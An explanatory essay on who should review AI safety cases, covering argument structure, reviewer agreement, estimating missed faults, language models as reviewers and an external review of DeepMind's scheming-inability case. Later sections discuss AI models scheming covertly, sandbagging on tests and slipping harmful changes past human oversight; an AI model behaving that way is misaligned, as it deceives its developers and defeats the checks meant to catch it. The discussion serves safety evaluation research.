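# Who should review an AI system's safety case, and how the make-up of the panel affects reliability

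## What a safety case is and what its reviewers decide

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular operating context. The organisation that builds the system usually writes the case before a decision on whether to build, license or deploy it. Formal safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026) and later spread to carmaking, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Since about 2024, governments and developers of "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have also taken up the idea. Someone other than the author has to judge the argument, and their conclusion depends partly on what they know and whom they answer to.

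The choice of reviewer matters more for a safety case than for the older rules-based approach it replaced, in which regulators prescribed design features and inspectors checked for them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the shift to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that rules did not push developers to assess the safety of their systems comprehensively. Under a safety case, the system is presumed unsafe until the developer shows that the risk is acceptable, and listing good practices is not enough. Reviewers therefore have to judge whether the developer's reasoning holds, and Buhl and colleagues concede that such review is subjective enough for inadequate cases sometimes to pass.

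### The parts

A claim is a statement that the author asserts to be true. Claims run from one broad claim at the top ("the system is safe enough to release") down to narrow ones that a test result can support directly. Evidence is whatever the author offers to support the narrowest claims, such as test scores, design documents, expert opinion or logs. The argument is the reasoning that explains why the evidence should persuade anyone of the claims. A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or a step in the argument.

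Much of the argument in a safety case consists of decomposition and substitution. In decomposition, the author splits a broad claim into parts and argues for each, which works only if the parts cover the whole claim. In substitution, the author replaces a claim with one about something similar that is easier to check. For example, the author might replace "the model is bad at finding software flaws" with "the model failed this set of flaw-finding exercises", which works only if the exercises resemble the real activity. A good author states these assumptions as separate claims so that reviewers can challenge them.

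The *GSN Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, describes two ways to challenge an argument. A rebuttal contradicts a claim directly, as when the author writes that a failure has never occurred and the reviewer produces an incident report. Undercutting accepts the facts but disputes the inference drawn from them. For example, the fact that a car is doing 80 miles an hour doesn't show that the driver is breaking the speed limit if the car is on a private road. In a safety case, undercutting is often the more awkward of the two to deal with, because every statement in the case can be true.

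Safety case writers usually set out the argument in a notation. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, uses diagrams that link claims ("goals"), reasoning steps ("strategies") and evidence ("solutions"). Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the British firm Adelard, uses similar diagrams but puts more emphasis on the written justification of each step. Assurance 2.0 is a stricter method that requires that no credible doubt remain that could change the conclusion. Outside reviewers applied it to a Google DeepMind safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

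Even a careful safety case does not prove that a system is safe. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, points out that whoever writes the case has to cover every circumstance the system will meet and everything that could go wrong, with finite resources. The steps of the argument are therefore inductive, meaning that they give strong reasons for a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Logic provides a test of soundness for deductive arguments, but Rushby writes that there is no satisfactory or generally agreed method for assessing inductive ones, so reviewers have to rely on their judgement.

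### An example: a model that cannot help attackers

Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a new model and claims that it gives attackers no meaningful help with cyberattacks. The developer defines this to mean that a technically literate person who isn't a security expert would perform below the level of a cybersecurity apprentice even with the model's help. The claim rests on four sub-claims.

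| Sub-claim | What the developer offers | A defeater that a reviewer might raise |
|---|---|---|
| The list of threats is complete | An analysis that combines kinds of attacker, methods and targets | The list covers attacks on software and omits deceptive e-mails to staff |
| The tests represent those threats | Scores on security puzzles in which the model must find a string hidden in a target system | Each puzzle is short, while a real break-in strings many steps together |
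| The model showed its full ability in the tests | Records of the prompts, tools and extra training that testers tried | An outsider with better tools gets a much higher score |
| Deployment matches the test conditions | A description of who gets access, and to what | Customers may retrain the model, and testers examined only the original |

The developer and the model are invented, but the structure is close to a published one. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out a cyber argument with nodes for complete threat models, representative test tasks and full use of the model's abilities. They treat the match between test conditions and the real world as an assumption attached to the tests. The table lists it separately because a reviewer may need different knowledge to check it. Goemans and colleagues call the overall argument an inability argument,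 the simplest kind. A developer whose model can do the dangerous thing has to argue something else, such as that its safeguards work.

The argument holds only if all four sub-claims are true. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each, and treats the doubts as statistically independent, their confidence in all four together is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. A second reviewer who is 85% confident in each gets 0.85⁴, or about 52%. A 10-point difference on each sub-claim becomes a difference of nearly 30 points in their confidence that all four are true. Goemans and colleagues write their claims as simply true or false, and suggest, as future work, attaching probabilities to the claims and carrying them through the argument.

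### Who reviews

The author's own organisation normally reviews a safety case first, and then an independent party reviews it. Tim Kelly, a York safety engineer, set out this order in a 2007 paper on reviewing assurance arguments, which Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) recount in *LLMs as Judges*. The developer prepares the case and reviews it internally, and a certification authority is responsible for accepting it. Buhl and colleagues sketch a similar process for AI, in which a developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer checks it, and a company board, regulator or other decision-maker makes the decision. Sometimes a regulator both checks the case and makes the decision.

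Internal review is valuable because the people who know a system best are often the hardest to convince. SCSC asks that internal reviewers either keep some distance from the writing of the case or be able to imagine what they would find unconvincing if the decision to accept it were theirs. Outside reviewers usually know less about the system than the author, who may skip steps that seem obvious from the inside. Length adds to the difficulty. Yu and colleagues cite the safety case for an air traffic control system, which can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. SCSC's engineers complain that reviewers have to do "industrial archaeology" to find the argument, and then spend rounds of comments on presentation.

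Kelly's paper also supplied the review procedure that SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2018) reprints. Reviewers first work out what the argument is, then check its form for circular reasoning and unsupported claims, then ask whether the author has explained the steps fully enough to follow, and only then try to defeat it. They also check that the documents cited as evidence exist and support the claims that rest on them. The steps are ordered from easy to hard. Software can do some of the checks of form, but trying to defeat the argument takes a great deal of knowledge of the field, especially when the reviewer has to notice something the argument leaves out.

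### Faults and verdicts

A review yields two products, and treating them as one causes much confusion about who should sit on a panel. A panel here means two or more reviewers who judge the same case and whose judgements someone combines.

One is a list of faults. A fault is any weakness that a reviewer could find, such as a missing hazard, an unsupported step, or a test that does not measure what the author claims. Only one reviewer needs to find a fault for it to go on the list, so the panel does not need to average its members' judgments. If one member of a five-person panel sees that the threat analysis in the cyber example leaves out deceptive e-mails, the omission is a fault even if the other four missed it, and they can usually confirm it within minutes of hearing about it.

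The other product is a verdict, the overall judgement on whether the safety case justifies the decision it is meant to support. The same document can deserve different verdicts for different decisions. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a worked safety case for a coding agent at a project gate, where the question is whether to fund further work. The safety case is therefore limited to the claim that a case for deployment could be made later, once controls and evidence are in place. A reviewer could reasonably find that it justifies funding but not deployment.

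After listing a safety case's faults, reviewers still have to decide how much each one matters before they can reach a verdict. For example, Feakins and colleagues, who write from the safety-engineering side, object that the cyber template goes straight from evidence to the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel kind of cyberattack, with no argument in between. The evidence consists of monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case and an emergency plan. The objection is fair, because monitoring shows that the developer might notice a new attack, not that there will be none. Goemans and colleagues partly concede this when they note that harm could arrive faster than anyone can respond. Reviewers who agree that this gap is a fault may still reach different verdicts, since one may only want another box added to the argument diagram while another may refuse release.

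An empty list of flaws does not amount to approval either. SCSC's engineers observe that an accepting authority that joins a review midway through a project will often decline to call the work acceptable. The most the author can hope for is a "non-negative" response, meaning that the authority sees no serious flaws as things stand. Yu and colleagues, summarising Kelly, make the absence of major flaws the test of final acceptance too. That test is safe only if the reviewers were able to see the flaws. A panel that didn't know how intrusions happen would list few flaws in the threat analysis, but the short list would not show that the analysis was sound. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and demand too much. In theory, they can always think of one more undercutting objection to an inductive argument, and SCSC warns against chasing a certainty that no case can reach.

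The choice of reviewers can affect the list of faults and the verdict differently. A new reviewer whose training differs from the others' may find faults they missed, which a panel picked for agreement may not find. If she finds nothing new, the list is no worse, though the panel loses time dismissing any false alarms she raises. Her effect on the verdict is harder to predict. She may weigh the same faults by the standards of another profession, so that the panel agrees less than before. Whether the combined verdict then improves depends on whether she weighs the faults better than the others do and on how the panel merges its judgements. A panel picked to find as many faults as possible may therefore struggle to reach a verdict that a second panel picked the same way would repeat.

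### Agreement is not truth

Reliability is the extent to which comparable reviewers would reach the same judgement about the same safety case. Accuracy is how close a judgement is to the truth about the system. Researchers often report reliability as an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated. They can calculate it without knowing whether any of the ratings is right.

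Suppose three machine-learning engineers separately review the safety case from the cyber example. Each studies the testers' prompts and tools, finds the work thorough, and concludes that the case justifies release. Because they agree completely, their reliability is perfect, but their verdict is wrong. The threat list omits deceptive e-mails, which the AI model is very good at writing, and none of the three has ever investigated a break-in. This is a shared error, a mistake that several reviewers make because they have the same training, information or incentives. SCSC similarly warns that two apparently separate analyses can start from one flawed model of the system, in which case the second adds little evidence to the first.

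If a fourth reviewer who used to investigate intrusions joins and votes no, agreement falls, but the panel gains its first correct judgement. A score based on agreement alone would treat her addition as making the panel worse. Reliability is still worth having, because reviewers who contradict each other cannot all be right. If five people split three to two on a yes-or-no verdict, at most three of them are correct. The level of agreement therefore limits how accurate the members can be on average, but it does not guarantee any minimum accuracy.

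Scoring reviewers against what happened afterwards hardly works for severe harms. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a probability of one in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. A system a thousand times worse, with a probability of one in ten thousand, would still get through a given year without such an event 99.99% of the time, compared with 99.99999% for a system exactly at the limit. A year without one is therefore almost no evidence of which system is running. An observer would have to watch the worse system for about 30,000 years to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such event.

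Smaller harms happen more often, but they are hard to score for other reasons. Whether a model gave an attacker "meaningful help" depends on what the attacker would have managed without it, and victims and governments do not always disclose how an attack worked. When reviewers reject a case and the developer holds the system back, nobody learns whether the system would have done harm. An accident does not prove that reviewers were wrong to accept a case, since a risk they rightly judged small can still come about. A safe system can also have a bad safety case. If the threat list omits deceptive e-mails and the model turns out to be unable to write convincing ones, no harm follows, but the reviewer who rejected the case was still right that it did not justify release.

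The same difficulty applies to safety cases as a whole. Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence that they work and that the nature of risk makes such evidence hard to produce, though most practitioners consider them effective. That opinion deserves some weight, but not much, because the accidents that would test it are rare for practitioners too. Researchers can measure two narrower things: how often reviewers agree, and how many faults they catch in a document whose faults are already known.

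## How many faults one reviewer finds in a safety case

One careful reviewer can easily miss half the faults another would find. The most direct evidence is a small, old study, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006), in which two people separately searched the same three safety cases. In the two cases where they found more than a handful of faults, each missed at least half of those the other found.

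### Two readers and three safety cases

The team, from the University of Virginia and NASA, collected eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three. The first supported a plan by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, to let aircraft fly with less vertical distance between them. The second concerned a Swiss store for radioactive waste in the Opalinus Clay rock formation. The third was a preliminary study for managing all of EUROCONTROL's airspace as one.

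Two members of the team independently read each case, marked any reasoning that looked faulty and noted why. They then compared notes and agreed on which of the marked passages were fallacies, meaning errors of reasoning rather than fact.

| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Different fallacies in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation of aircraft | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
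| Radioactive waste store | 3 (1 later withdrawn) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The most common fallacy in the vertical separation case was giving reasons irrelevant to the conclusion. For example, the author offered four premises for the claim that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight-crew training was valid. Only one of them concerned validity, and the others said that various parts of the training had a specification. In the airspace case, the author concluded that the whole airspace was safe because each area was, without considering what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next area. Both readers caught that error. They did worse on unclear language. In the vertical separation case, each marked two ambiguous passages and missed the two that the other marked.

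The totals for the vertical separation case depend heavily on whether a repeated fallacy counts once or every time. Fifteen of the 29 fallacies were instances of the same bad step. Reviewer A marked it a few times and then stopped, while reviewer B marked it every time. If the repeated step counts once, the total falls from 29 to 15. On that count, reviewer A found 11 or 12 and reviewer B only four or five, with one or two in common. B therefore found at most about a third of the different fallacies, despite looking like the more thorough reader in the table. Greenwell and colleagues note that A had more background in logic and found a greater variety of fallacies.

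This is weak evidence for a general rate. The two readers also wrote the paper, nobody else checked their decisions, and they used two people to get a fuller list of faults, not to measure how consistent reviewers are. They also read far less than a real reviewer would. For the two air traffic cases, they read only the argument diagrams, which were nine pages and two pages long.

The team picked these three cases because people without expertise in air traffic or nuclear waste could follow them, which is a more serious limit for anyone choosing a panel. The readers judged the form of the arguments, not whether the systems were safe. Someone reading the cyber example that way could notice that the developer gives no reason to think its puzzles resemble real attacks. They would be much less likely to notice that deceptive e-mails are missing from the threat list, because the list makes sense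 without them.

Fallacies are also only one kind of fault. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, sorted the defeaters in published safety arguments into seven broad categories. Logical fallacies are one category, the system's operating conditions are another, and weak evidence is a third. In one of their examples, the claim that a small drone's battery holds enough charge for its flight fails if nobody has calibrated the battery monitor. A reader has to know something about drones to think of that. Greenwell's two readers mostly found different faults, even though they were searching for a narrow class of fault in short documents chosen to be readable.

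### Estimating what both reviewers missed

The overlap between two reviewers' lists gives a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one reviewer finds n₁ faults, another finds n₂, and m faults appear on both lists. The first reviewer has therefore caught m of the second reviewer's n₂ faults. If the second list is a fair sample of all the faults in the document, the first reviewer catches about m/n₂ of everything there is to find. The n₁ faults on the first list are that fraction of the unknown total N, so n₁ = N × m/n₂, which rearranges to:

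N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The first reviewer listed 12 faults and the second listed 10, with 4 in common, so the first caught 40% of the second's faults. If the first reviewer also caught 40% of all the faults, the total is 30. The pair found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different faults, so about 12 remain. Small chance differences in the overlap change the estimated total considerably. It would have been 40 if the reviewers had shared three faults, and 24 if they had shared five.

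Greenwell and colleagues did not make this calculation, but their counts are enough to do it. For the whole airspace case, the formula gives 10 × 8 / 4 = 20 fallacies, of which the readers found 14. For the vertical separation case, it gives about 68, of which they found 29. Counting the repeated step once lowers that estimate to between 30 and 55, depending on how the fallacies found by both readers are distributed, and lowers the number found to 15. None of these estimates deserves much weight, but they all suggest that two readers missed a substantial share of the fallacies in a few pages of diagrams.

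The formula underestimates the number of faults when both reviewers notice the same easy ones. Suppose a safety case has 10 easy faults and 40 hard ones, and each of two reviewers has an 80% chance of noticing any easy fault and a 10% chance of noticing any hard one. On average, each finds 12 faults, 8 easy and 4 hard. They have about 6.8 in common, of which 6.4 are easy (10 × 0.8²) and 0.4 are hard (40 × 0.1²). The formula gives 12 × 12 / 6.8, or about 21 faults in total. Having found about 17 between them, the reviewers would conclude that four were left, when there would actually be 33.

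Let N be the true number of faults, p₁ and p₂ the two reviewers' average chances of noticing a fault, and c the covariance between their chances across all the faults. The covariance is positive when faults that are easy for one reviewer tend to be easy for the other. The expected number of faults that both reviewers find is N(p₁p₂ + c), so the formula gives an estimate of roughly N × p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + c), which is below N whenever c is positive.

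The formula's estimate is worst when there are faults that neither reviewer could ever notice. If two of the machine-learning engineers who missed the deceptive e-mails had listed the same few smaller faults, the formula would have given an estimate of zero remaining faults.

The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer reads only the threat analysis and the other reads only the test results, their lists will have no faults in common, and the formula will require dividing by zero, however complete the lists are. False alarms also raise the estimate, because they lengthen one list without adding to the overlap. The fallacy that Reviewer A withdrew in the waste store case would have raised the estimate in this way if the pair had not discussed it.

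Reviewers also have to write their lists before they talk to each other. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, had two analysts label remarks from interviews. The analysts agreed on 57% of the detailed labels when working alone and 97% after discussing them. The 97% figure is useful for settling on a final set of labels, but it could not be used to estimate what both analysts had missed.

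Two reviewers with similar training should treat the estimate as a minimum. A high estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but a low one is a weak reason to stop, because the reviewers may share a blind spot. A panel that mixes disciplines may find more of the faults that are hard to spot, but it makes the formula's result harder to interpret.

### What practitioners rely on

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems. (An assurance case is the same kind of argument as a safety case, but it may concern another property, such as security.) All 19 had used review to gain confidence in a case, and 16 had been reviewers themselves. Twelve had used defeaters, nine had used checklists, and only two had tried numerical confidence methods on a real system.

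Nine of the 19 participants raised the concern that people assessing the same case reach different results. One said the field relies on peer review more than they were comfortable with. The researchers recruited them through their own professional contacts, so these proportions may not hold for the whole profession. Still, the participants had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance, and they were describing their own work.

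A "review" can involve very different amounts of effort. Some participants contrasted checking spelling, notation and style with going through the argument step by step, and only five described doing the latter. Holloway and Wasson (2021) give a procedure for step-by-step review in *A Primer on Argument Assessment*. The reviewer isolates each step and asks whether its form is proper, whether the premises are believable and relevant, whether the reasoning is acceptable, and whether all of that justifies accepting the conclusion to the required level of confidence. They write that answers about form should not vary between reviewers, but they do not say this about the other answers. They also do not claim that anyone has used the procedure as written on an actual project.

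Checking a safety case step by step is slow. Diemert and colleagues mention an industrial assurance case with about 500 elements. At ten minutes per element, one pass would take 83 hours, or more than two working weeks, not counting time spent on the supporting documents. One participant said that checking every decomposition in a large case becomes labour-intensive, and 13 of the 19 participants named extra work as an obstacle to assessing confidence properly. A reviewer who has only two days will skim, and will probably find the same easy faults as other reviewers with that much time.

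### Arguing against the case

Reviewers also miss faults because of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes and pass over evidence against it. Safety cases encourage this bias because the author sets out to show that the system is safe. The reviewer then reads evidence that the author has already chosen and ordered.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that one can always argue that something is safe, and produce evidence for it, whether or not it is. She adds that there is almost no evidence that safety cases work, and that most of those she has seen in the safety literature are incorrect. She concludes that regulators should not certify a system on the basis of an argument for its safety.

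In Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, engineers start from the danger. They map how people and machines control a hazardous process, work out what limits that control has to enforce, and then search for scenarios in which the control would fail. She reports that one such assessment, of accidental launch in a new missile defence system, found so many scenarios that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of them, every component was working as intended. This is Leveson's account of her own method, and it doesn't show how many of the scenarios a hostile reviewer of a safety case would have found.

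Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the British safety case regime for offshore oil and gas, defends safety cases in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, a reply to Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). He accepts her point about confirmation bias and says it is why British and Australian regulators put so much weight on challenging what companies submit. He thinks she gives too little attention to the regulator. He also disputes her statement that industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates, and says she gives no source for it. He agrees with her that rigorous studies are lacking, and points out that rules-based regulation has the same trouble proving that anything is safe.

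Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also reject some criticisms, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development, but they consider confirmation bias a credible one. Tracy White, who has written several safety cases, was less willing to concede the point in a 2014 exchange on an engineers' mailing list. White granted that an author starts out intending to argue that the system is safe, but replied that the author can only claim what the evidence supports. This is a fair answer to the charge that authors overclaim, but it does little to address the charge that they never looked for evidence against their argument.

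Wilkinson's reply puts the burden on the reviewer, so the reviewer's instructions matter. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) argues that a good safety case must also address why the system may be unsafe. A panel can go further and ask one member to argue that the system is unsafe. In the cyber example, she would suppose that a customer had used the model to break into a company, and then work out how. Asking how the attacker got in leads to deceptive e-mails fairly quickly, while asking whether the list of threats is complete may not, because the reviewer's attention stays on the threats already listed.

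The best evidence that arguing against a safety case helps comes from a participant interviewed by Diemert and colleagues, whose team had written a safety case for each release of its product. When the team first tried arguing against its own case, it discovered "something like 25 problems" it had not seen before, about 12 of which had no easy fix. This is one person's recollection, with no comparison group, and an ordinary rereading might also have found some of the problems. But the team knew the product well and had gone over the argument for earlier releases, so it is hard to attribute all 25 to a second look.

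Several of Diemert's participants said that they do not know when to stop arguing against a case, whereas older methods of hazard analysis have completion criteria. Two people who raise defeaters separately and compare their lists could use capture-recapture as a rough stopping rule, though it tends to make their search look more complete than it is. Some participants also feared that leaving answered objections in the final document would invite criticism from readers unused to the practice. That fear gives authors a reason to delete the record of reviewers' doubts, which the next reviewer needs.

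The results also depend on who does the analysis. Gohar and colleagues describe the search for defeaters as unstructured and reliant on the analyst's judgement and creativity, and warn that it can become superficial. They offer their categories as a checklist, which would prompt a reviewer to ask about operating conditions, but she would still need to know which conditions cause trouble.

More reviewers with the same tools may not help either. *The Next Accident Awaits*, a 2014 discussion on the same mailing list, describes a new air traffic standard that a great many experts on both sides of the Atlantic had produced and vetted. The contributor's research team easily found important cases missing from the supporting analysis. The contributor blames inadequate methods of analysis and doubts that review can make up for them. This is a critic's account, but it fits the arithmetic above. If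 every reviewer has a near-zero chance of noticing a fault, adding more reviewers barely raises the chance that the panel finds it.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model doesn't tire when reading a 500-element argument, so it is an obvious candidate for the slow parts of review. Yu and colleagues tested four models on four assurance cases, including one for a drug-infusion pump and one for part of Baidu's self-driving software. Each model reviewed each case five times for every combination of the four steps in Kelly's procedure and three kinds of instruction, for a total of 960 reviews. One of the researchers then scored every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful it was.

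The models did much better when the instructions broke the task into steps. With bare instructions, their average scores ranged from 2.92 to 3.59. The table shows their scores when they had both the steps and a worked example.

| Model | Average over all measures | Informativeness when trying to defeat the argument | Usefulness when trying to defeat the argument | Usefulness when checking form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
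| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.95 | 1.10 | 3.00 | 1.90 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.19 | 1.20 | 3.15 | 2.35 |
| GPT-4o | 2.49 | 1.30 | 3.35 | 2.55 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.53 | 1.20 | 3.55 | 3.50 |

The objections the models raised to defeat an argument were very clearly explained but only moderately useful. Three of the four models were noticeably more useful on matters of form. In the infusion-pump case, for example, GPT-4.1 found all five labels that the human authors had mistakenly used more than once. Across the experiments, however, the models reliably found at least half of the duplicated labels but not all of them, and they sometimes missed claims that had no support.

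Gemini also reported a fault that did not exist. Two claims in the infusion-pump case had the same label, one with supporting evidence and one without, and Gemini listed both as unsupported. All four models made errors of this sort. They also flagged cited documents that they had not been given, which is of no use to an engineer who has those documents on file.

Yu and colleagues still want people to refine the models' reviews, both for these reasons and because human reviewers may trust a fluent report too much and check less themselves. The researchers also had no agreed list of the faults in each case, so they could not calculate what share of faults a model finds or how many of its objections are false. A review could score well for clarity and usefulness and still miss the most important fault. The scores also reflect one person's opinion, although two of the researchers worked out the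 scoring guidelines together.

The models did not agree with one another either. Each model also graded the cases, and the researchers measured agreement between the grades with Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The values ran from −0.16 to 0.15. The average grades were similar, mostly around 3 out of 5, but the models did not give the same grades to the same cases.

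All four models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do. Even with better models, researchers who want to learn how many faults a model or a person catches have to plant known faults in a safety case and count how many the reviewer reports. Greenwell and colleagues planned similar trials in 2006 to test whether their list of fallacies helped students and engineers pick out the fallacious arguments from a set.

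Until someone has measured a model this way, it is best used as an extra reader whose objections a person checks. Confirming that a claim has no evidence under it takes a minute or two, while finding that claim among 500 others can take days. A panel should be wary of counting two runs of the same model as two reviewers. The same faults are likely to be easy for both runs to find, and the large overlap would make it look as if almost no faults remained undiscovered.

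## Which expertise an AI safety case needs

More time and a better procedure help reviewers find only the faults they can recognise. Whoever picks the panel therefore has to work out which questions the safety case raises and who could answer them. For now, they have to infer this from the content of each sub-claim, without trials showing which specialists catch which faults.

### Who can check each sub-claim

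The four sub-claims in the cyber example, modelled on the template by Goemans and colleagues, call for different kinds of knowledge. To judge whether the threat list is complete, a reviewer has to know what attackers do and where they would most like help. Someone who has investigated break-ins is the obvious choice. She would notice that deceptive e-mails are missing, and she may also know from past cases that amateurs tend to give up after getting into a network because they can't tell which machines matter. If the list leaves out that stage, the model could help amateurs past their main obstacle without affecting any test score. A safety engineer is used to listing dangers but would be a poor substitute for her. Feakins and colleagues point out that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields. Safety engineers mostly study accidents, which don't involve an adversary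 who looks for another way in when blocked.

The investigator can also judge whether the tests resemble real attacks, but someone trained in evaluation and statistics has to judge how much can be concluded from the scores. Suppose the model fails all 20 security puzzles. A model that solves 5% of such puzzles would fail all 20 about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 95% confidence, 20 failures rule out only success rates above about 14%. Yet an attacker who used a model with a 5% success rate against 50 targets would have a 92% chance of getting into at least one.

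These figures are valid only if the puzzles are statistically independent. If the 20 puzzles are variations on four, the developer has closer to four independent results, which rule out only success rates above about 53%. A security specialist who found every puzzle realistic would have no particular reason to notice this problem.

Someone who has trained and tested language models should judge whether the model showed its full ability. Developers train many models to refuse requests that look like hacking. If the model refused 12 of the 20 puzzles, its score is weak evidence of what it can do, and a customer who retrained it might remove the refusals. A machine-learning engineer would see the refusals in the test logs. A statistician who received only a table of passes and failures would count each one as a failure. The engineer would also ask whether the model could have done badly on purpose,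 which researchers call sandbagging.

A system safety engineer is best placed to compare the deployment with the test conditions. She would ask whether "the system" means the model alone or includes the tools, memory and other software around it, and what can change after approval. Suppose the developer tested the March version of the model but updates it every month. By June, customers are using an untested version. Specialists who check only the test report would miss this, because the report is accurate for the March version.

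The deployment sub-claim also depends on people. Suppose the developer promises that staff will vet every customer who asks to retrain the model. A specialist in human factors, the study of how people perform under real working conditions, would ask how many requests come in and whether the staff who vet them answer to the sales manager. If two employees handle 300 requests in an eight-hour day, each request gets just over three minutes. Reviewers from other fields would probably assume that the vetting happens as promised.

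A panel doesn't need five people to cover these five fields, since one reviewer may have worked in several. Buhl and colleagues want a review body to have expertise in frontier AI and in risk assessment, and suggest that it consult outsiders on questions in their fields. That is cheaper than a large panel, but the panel has to know when to ask. It can easily see that test scores need a statistician, but if it believes the threat list is complete, it has no reason to consult an investigator. So if only one specialist can have a permanent seat, the person who knows the threatened field has the strongest claim to it.

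The right mix of expertise also depends on the safety case's argument. If a developer argues that monitoring will stop misuse, the panel needs to know much more about how the monitoring staff work, and the puzzle scores matter less.

### Six reviewers and DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. They argued that to cause such harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and the setting it is running in. They then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of the two.

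*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, describes how six outside reviewers examined this argument. Each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. Between them they knew system safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluation, though some had never worked on a safety case before. They had less contact with DeepMind than METR, an AI evaluation organisation, had with Anthropic when reviewing its risk reports. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers do not report whether it did, and their paper includes no reply from DeepMind to the criticisms.

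The team first read about safety cases. Each member then read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that nobody's first impressions would influence the others. They then divided the work. Two people checked the logic of every step, each taking one branch of the argument and then criticising the other's work. Others built a model of the system, weighed the test evidence or read the papers DeepMind had cited. The team also brainstormed ways the AI model could cause harm before settling on three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion. The team used these to challenge DeepMind's reliance on behavioural tests, on human oversight, and on evidence about the AI model without evidence about the organisation running it.

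The reviewers do not say who found what, so the table matches some of their findings to the field whose training would most naturally lead to them.

| Finding | Closest field |
|---|---|
| DeepMind did not define "severe harm", or say whether "internal deployment" covered only DeepMind or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees | System safety engineering |
| Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness were variations on one task | Evaluation and statistics |
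| The tests mainly examined the model without the memory, tools and other software it might have in use | Machine learning and system safety engineering |
| A paper that DeepMind cited on the need for situational awareness also describes failures that do not require it | Machine learning, especially AI safety research |
| DeepMind gave no worked examples for its claim that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm | Human and organisational factors |

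In those nine tests, the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests in the set of 11. They also thought that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. Overall, they judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked the abilities on the tasks DeepMind designed, and weakly supported the claim that it would lack them in real use.

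In the logic check, the reviewers raised a more consequential objection, that either stealth or situational awareness might be enough for severe harm. A model without situational awareness, for example, could still do harm if someone gave it the relevant information. DeepMind had argued that severe harm requires both abilities, so it needed to show only that Gemini lacked one. If either is enough, DeepMind would have to show that Gemini lacked both. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident that the model lacks stealth and 90% confident that it lacks situational awareness, and treats the two doubts as statistically independent. She can be 99% confident that it lacks at least one, but only 81% confident that it lacks both.

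The reviewers cited two accidents in response to the claim about human oversight. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in Britain alone. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The CrowdStrike outage easily exceeds the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which they set at $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, but Knight's loss falls short of it.

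DeepMind could reply that it was writing about deliberate sabotage and that nobody at either company was hiding anything. A saboteur would have to get a harmful change past colleagues who might be looking for one. But the accidents show that one approved change can do enormous damage, which makes it harder to believe that only the stealthiest humans could do that much damage on purpose.

The reviewers also argued that an AI system can act faster and on a larger scale than an employee, and that the people checking its work may tire or come to trust it too much. This part of their review is general, and the reviewers do not list human factors among the team's fields. A human factors specialist might have been able to estimate how much work a given number of people could check.

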